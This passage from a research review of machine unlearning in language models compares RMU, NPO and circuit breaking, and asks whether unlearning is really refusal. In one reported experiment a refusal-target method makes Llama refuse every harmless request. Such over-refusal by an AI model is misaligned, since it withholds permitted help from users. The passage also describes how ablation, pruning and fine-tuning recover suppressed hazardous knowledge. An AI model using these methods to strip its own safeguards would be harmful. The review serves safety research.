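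Zhai and colleagues also replaced r with a random vector of the same length, while keeping the detector's restriction to unused directions. Forget quality fell to 0.466 and general ability slipped to 0.60. They conclude that the abstention direction "carries the forget signal". But 0.466 is a p-value far above the usual threshold, so the model with the random vector also passed the test. The difference from the abstention direction's 0.96 is also hard to interpret, because changing one setting of the fit from 10 to 5 or 30 reduced that score to 0.628 or 0.545, and Zhai and colleagues had picked the best value.

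The detector mattered more. Without the restriction to unused directions, general ability fell to 0.36 even at the weakest push reported, and forget quality reached only 0.27. The method is selective because it detects when to push, and the choice of direction seems secondary.

### Changing only the target

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of targets, since it keeps the training method the same and changes only the vector. Its forget loss moves an activation a towards a + c·u, where u is a vector of length one and c sets the strength of the push. The vector u is either random or represents a concept. A concept vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier trained on activations from two contrasting sets of prompts. For refusal, the two sets are harmful and harmless instructions.

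The results for Zephyr-7B show the average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and one side behaviour for each concept, all in percent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 54.4% on WMDP and 58.4% on MMLU.

| Target | WMDP | MMLU | Side behaviour measured | Original | Random target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 26.7 | 51.7 | Harmless requests refused | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
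| Truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | Single-answer questions right on TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 54.8 | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Naming capitals | 27.4 | 54.8 | Capitals given without instructions | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

Every target brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing, as did the random vectors in the same experiments, which gave accuracies between 25.4% and 26.0%. The targets differed in their other effects. A model pushed towards "name the capital" lost as much hazardous knowledge as one pushed towards refusal, but it became better at naming capitals instead of more likely to refuse.

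Unlearning with the refusal target made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless test request, up from 3.8%. WMDP accuracy dropped from 58.7% to 31.8%, compared with 34.0% with a random vector, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 63.8% to 62.5%. Somebody who looked only at these two benchmarks would call the unlearning successful, although the model had become useless as an assistant. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia text without instructions, so training may never have taught the model to hold back the push toward the refusal target on ordinary requests. The push toward the random vector may also have spread to ordinary requests unnoticed, because Dang and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases, which would miss other damage to the replies.

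They also trained Llama to move forget-set activations away from the refusal vector. This cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%, yet WMDP accuracy still fell to 38.4%. General damage explains part of this fall, since MMLU accuracy dropped to 55.1%. But the model kept about 78% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and only 40% on WMDP, so hazardous knowledge had become harder to extract even though the model rarely refused.

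Another experiment by Dang and colleagues shows that the push needs a fixed direction. When they drew a new random vector at every training step, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original ones, because pushes in constantly changing directions cancel out. With one fixed random vector, accuracy dropped to 26.5% and the cosine similarity to 0.11. If that vector was roughly at right angles to the original activations, the push was about nine times as long as the activations themselves. After the next layer's normalization, little information about the question would remain, regardless of what the vector represents.

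Dang and colleagues do not claim to erase knowledge, and they concede that their method may only mask it. Their comparison, together with the noise target and the random version of Nullify, shows that a refusal vector is enough to suppress answers, but so are many other vectors, including meaningless ones. Therefore, if a model has stopped answering, or if one direction hides its answers, that is no reason to suspect refusal in particular.

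A model's behaviour outside the forget set is a better clue. If NPO worked by strengthening a chat model's refusal direction, its models might also refuse harmless requests there more often, as Llama did with the refusal target. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence, because a precise detector could limit the push along that direction to the forgotten subject.

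## Whether restored answers make unlearning a form of refusal

Ablation shows that many unlearned models keep much of what they seemed to have lost. Łucki and colleagues go further and conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". Their experiments are good evidence for the practical claim that the same attacks can extract hazardous knowledge despite either one. But it doesn't follow that the same mechanism blocks the answers in both cases.

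### The argument from shared weaknesses

Earlier studies had found that safety training often leaves harmful abilities in place, and that it can be undone by removing a direction, deleting a small share of the weights, or fine-tuning on harmless data. Łucki and colleagues tried all three methods on their RMU and NPO models and on the DPO model, which represented safety training. Each method, as well as specially optimized prompts, restored at least part of the lost accuracy in every model.

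The deleted weights were those that mattered for the hazardous questions but not for MMLU. They made up 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, less than half the share in the other two models, and deleting them raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%.

Each model may depend on a small share of its weights to block answers, but those weights aren't necessarily the same across models. Łucki and colleagues calculated a separate set for each model, and 0.9% of 7 billion weights is more than 60 million. An overlap between these sets and the weights that an ordinary chat model needs to refuse would be more direct evidence that unlearning is a form of refusal. Dependence on a direction isn't specific to refusal either. Random vectors can also suppress answers, and removing the refusal direction from an RMU-type model restored no measurable biology accuracy.

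The DPO model is also an unusual example of safety training. It lost nearly all its multiple-choice accuracy, whereas ordinary chat models still choose the right answers to multiple-choice questions they refuse in conversation. The experiment therefore compares RMU and NPO with another form of unlearning, which uses refusals as targets, rather than with an ordinary chat model's refusals.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

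Other evidence of hidden knowledge doesn't depend on directions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that fast relearning is hard to interpret without knowing how fast a model without the knowledge would learn it. The training examples may also teach some of the tested answers. Deeb and Roger therefore split the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V, so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. After unlearning both groups, they retrained the model on T and tested it on V.

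Their definition of removal doesn't refer to any mechanism either. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and treat the answer as a random variable Y. If θ stands for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, U has removed the fact when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. I is then one bit if the year can still be determined from the weights, and zero if the weights would have been the same whichever year was true.

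Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B and three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training the model on incorrect answers. Then they retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities, the retrained models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining.

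This percentage is higher than the share of the gap recovered because it also counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model at 88% of that would score 61.6%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is 36% of the original score. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery in this example is 81%. That is still most of the knowledge, and the facts in T could not have supplied it.

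Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented names and birth years, which let them check their test. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. That is a little above guessing, but it is the best result from a range of learning rates and training lengths, so chance probably explains part of the excess.

RMU was again easy to reverse on the birthdays, but after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the models recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would score about the same, so these two methods may have removed the facts.

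A further experiment makes real removal more plausible. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on some of them brought the others back to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, so its failure elsewhere is unlikely to come from a general weakness of the test. But Deeb and Roger warn that it could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place.

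These results support Xiang and colleagues' warning that fine-tuned facts, such as those about the TOFU authors, may respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in the original training. But steering restored many TOFU answers after gradient ascent, so fine-tuned facts don't always disappear.

### The same weaknesses without refusal

Training a model on incorrect answers teaches it to state falsehoods, which is not refusal. Yet facts from the original training were as recoverable after this method as after RMU and gradient difference, although it had lowered accuracy less to begin with. Since facts can also be recovered from a model trained to give wrong answers, their recovery does not specifically indicate refusal.

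Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide an even clearer case. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to match the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

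The bilingual model's training included no refusals. It was trained to match the ordinary output of a model that had never learned Korean, which is about as good a target as unlearning could have, but its Korean ability still came back quickly. The relearning data was Korean text, not unrelated material, so this doesn't exactly repeat Łucki and colleagues' test. It shows that a model can retain an ability even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it.

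Safety training and most unlearning are both done by fine-tuning, which is a likelier reason that both are easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study in which Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. If nearly any behaviour taught this way is easy to undo, the ease of undoing both is weak evidence that they work alike inside the model.

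### A classifier in front of an ability

One of the two researchers behind the July 2024 note on Zephyr-7B distinguished refusal from unlearning in the discussion that followed it. On this view, refusal is like an implicit classifier in front of the model. The model refuses when the classifier flags a prompt as harmful, but it can still answer a harmful prompt that the classifier misses, because its ability is intact. Unlearning is meant to interfere with the ability itself, so that the model couldn't answer even if the classifier failed. The researcher described this as a personal way of thinking about the terms, not their accepted meaning.

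Some systems put a classifier in front of the model. Łucki and colleagues left out one such method, embedding-corrupted prompts, although it outperformed the others. They don't count it as unlearning because it filters prompts before they reach the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

RMU is harder to classify. Distinguishing unlearning from refusal overstates what RMU achieves, because ablation restores most of the ability. But the distinction does capture the difference between disrupting the processing of a question and declining to answer it.

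One of RMU's developers, replying to the note, was unsure whether to classify RMU as unlearning or as robust refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name. Zou and colleagues had used that term for a method that extends RMU to other kinds of harm. The name is useful because it describes an interruption without implying that the knowledge is gone or that the model declines to share it.

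Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reached nearly the same conclusion as Łucki and colleagues, that unlearning produces "a filter that makes the model refuse". They tested RMU and LLMU, which uses gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on harmless text. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on general web text restored almost all the lost accuracy.

Unlike the usual WMDP scoring, theirs required the model to produce an answer letter, and they also reported accuracy on only those questions where it did. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions that the model answered at all. The results on WMDP's biology questions, in percent, were:

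| | Correct overall | Gave an answer letter (calculated) | Correct when it gave one | Correct after fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66.3 | 100 | 66.5 | – |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 27 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 37 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 71.0 | 100 | 71.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 5 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 36 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

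The LLMU models rarely gave a letter, but when they did, they were right nearly as often as before unlearning. This resembles a classifier that blocks most answers while the underlying ability stays intact. The RMU models gave a letter more often but chose much less accurately, so something had disrupted the choice itself. Both sets of models recovered almost fully, which shows that similar recovery can result from different mechanisms.

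The high LLMU accuracy may come from questions that didn't trigger the suppression, in which case it is weak evidence about the blocked ones. When the researchers unlearned general biology from Wikipedia instead, LLMU models were less accurate on the questions they answered (47.2% for Zephyr and 57.2% for Llama). It is also doubtful that the models refuse the questions they leave unanswered. Doshi and Stickland write that a model that doesn't choose an option outputs a random character, and that unlearned models respond to harmful questions with nonsense.

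A model can also stop producing harmless output while keeping the ability behind it. In an experiment on Gemma 3 described in *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026), researchers suppressed a single feature specific to French. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its MMLU performance stayed intact. The researchers conclude that such interventions change what a model tends to say but not its knowledge.

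In one respect, the French result is closer to refusal than to RMU. A chat model that refuses to answer a hazardous question in conversation can usually still recognize the right option, much as the altered Gemma could still understand French. RMU takes away recognition too, at least on multiple-choice tests. But nothing suggests that Gemma was refusing to write French, so a model that loses the output but keeps the comprehension isn't necessarily refusing.

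### Models that never learned the material

To interpret a recovery, researchers need to know what the same intervention does to a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They compiled a list of terms from the WMDP biology documents and, for the main part of training, filtered out every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text.

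They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the weights at six layers so that activations on hazardous text become perpendicular to what they were, while activations on harmless text stay the same. Circuit breaking is similar enough to RMU that the comparison with the filtered models is informative.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly restored hazardous biology answers in the circuit-broken models but had no such effect on the filtered ones. The filtered models provide the baseline that earlier relearning tests lacked, and the contrast suggests that answers which return after unrelated training were already in the model. Even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models directly on hazardous biology papers, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with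 earlier safeguards.

The models also behaved differently when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts they had never learned. The circuit-broken models still failed, so their training had also disrupted their ability to use information on the subject. Giving an unlearned model the relevant passage would be a simple way to distinguish ignorance from this kind of disruption, although a model that refuses might also fail the test.

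### Why ablation studies need this control

Such a control is even more necessary for multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model with no hazardous knowledge could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing if it has learned shortcuts like this. An unlearned model that scores close to 25% seems to have lost these shortcuts on biology questions along with the facts, and ablation may restore both. The NPO model scored 45% after ablation, slightly less than the longest-option rule.

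Removing a random direction doesn't address this problem, because the suppression stays in place and the model still can't use the shortcuts. An unchanged MMLU score doesn't address it either, because the suppression may affect test-taking only on the forgotten subject. Testing a model that never learned the hazardous material would show how accurate a model can be using shortcuts alone. Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the RMU result, where ablation restored the original model's full 64% accuracy, but they make the partial recoveries harder to interpret.

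O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter tests. For the first, they removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models scored near chance on this second test.

Changing a model's activations could still give misleading results on the multiple-choice version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues optimized activation perturbations to make the models answer 32 questions correctly, then applied them to new questions. In the filtered models, this raised multiple-choice accuracy surprisingly far, but not accuracy on the version without options. They suspect that the perturbations brought out general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions. Training on deliberately false biology documents also often raised the filtered models'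 scores, although the models couldn't have learned correct facts from them.

An ablation vector is less likely to have this effect, because researchers compute it from averages and don't optimize it for correct answers. The result is still a good reason to repeat the ablation experiments without visible options and with a filtered model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models, each with and without circuit breaking. Researchers could remove the direction that circuit breaking adds from both the filtered and unfiltered models. Any accuracy that returns only in the unfiltered model would come from hazardous knowledge.

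None of the ablation experiments described so far includes a model that never learned the forgotten material. Peleg and colleagues argue that no true reference model exists for what a model knows, because training one on a corpus that provably excludes a subject is too expensive. They instead use TOFU's fictitious authors, a subject the model doesn't know, but this still doesn't show how a model that never learned the forgotten material would behave. The filtered models could now serve as a reference for biology, although no one can prove that a filter caught every relevant document.

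The nearest equivalent on TOFU is the depth score, for which Lee and colleagues used models trained without some of TOFU's fictional authors. They checked the score on models trained without part of the forget set. With the smallest version of Llama, it was 0.15 when a tenth of the set was left out and 0.50 when half was. The score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it better than any of the 19 other measures they tried. But this method copies activations between models, and it doesn't test what removing a direction would do in models that never saw the forget set.

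Distillation may provide a control that takes less compute. When Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a new network to imitate an unlearned model, the new network kept the visible behaviour but relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. If ablation restored answers in an unlearned model but not in its distilled copy, that would be good evidence that the answers came from knowledge left in the unlearned model's weights.

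These controls would strengthen the case that knowledge remains, but they wouldn't show that refusal hides it. O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, had no chat training and so no ordinary refusal mechanism to compare with. To make that comparison, someone would have to train both the filtered and unfiltered models to refuse harmful requests, then apply biology unlearning to both.

### What the word unlearning should cover

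Part of the dispute is about the meaning of the word. Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified training data. Let D be the training set and F the part to forget. Because training is partly random, they compare distributions of models:

distance(unlearned models, models trained on D without F) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is zero for exact unlearning. Under this definition, lowering a WMDP score doesn't count as unlearning, because hazardous biology isn't a precisely specified subset of the training data. Yoon and colleagues call lowering the score capability suppression. They classify RMU as "internal representation obfuscation" and LUNAR as behavioural refusal.

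This classification fits the evidence better than treating all unlearning as refusal, because it separates RMU from methods designed to make a model decline to answer. But it sorts methods by what their designers intended, and a method may produce a mechanism they didn't intend.

The definition also doesn't specify how to measure the distance, and Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to compare behaviour instead of weights. The bilingual model that imitated the English-only one would then meet the definition, at least on the text used for the comparison, although it could recover its Korean quickly. For safety, the measure would have to include behaviour after fine-tuning or ablation.

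Deeb and Roger's definition concerns facts, and it can lead to a different conclusion from Yoon and colleagues' definition. Suppose the founding year of the World Health Organization appears both in an article that must be deleted and in an encyclopedia that stays in the training data. A model retrained without the article could still give the year. Yoon and colleagues would count that as successful unlearning, but by Deeb and Roger's standard the fact is still there. This result may satisfy someone who wants the article deleted, but it wouldn't satisfy a developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact from a model.

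Ren and colleagues keep the broad use of "unlearning" but separate methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it, and they put RMU in the second group. They think data protection law may require strong guarantees that knowledge is removed, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppressing the output. But Li and colleagues proposed unlearning hazardous knowledge because people kept getting past refusals, so accepting suppression gives up part of the original reason for unlearning it.

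Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who can change the model. RMU's developer explained that the original work was mostly concerned with attackers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface, where the company can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model. These attackers can't remove a direction from the activations, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can, and can also fine-tune it on unrelated text. For open-weight models, whether suppression works through refusal or by pushing activations in a random direction hardly matters to safety, because the knowledge can be recovered either way.
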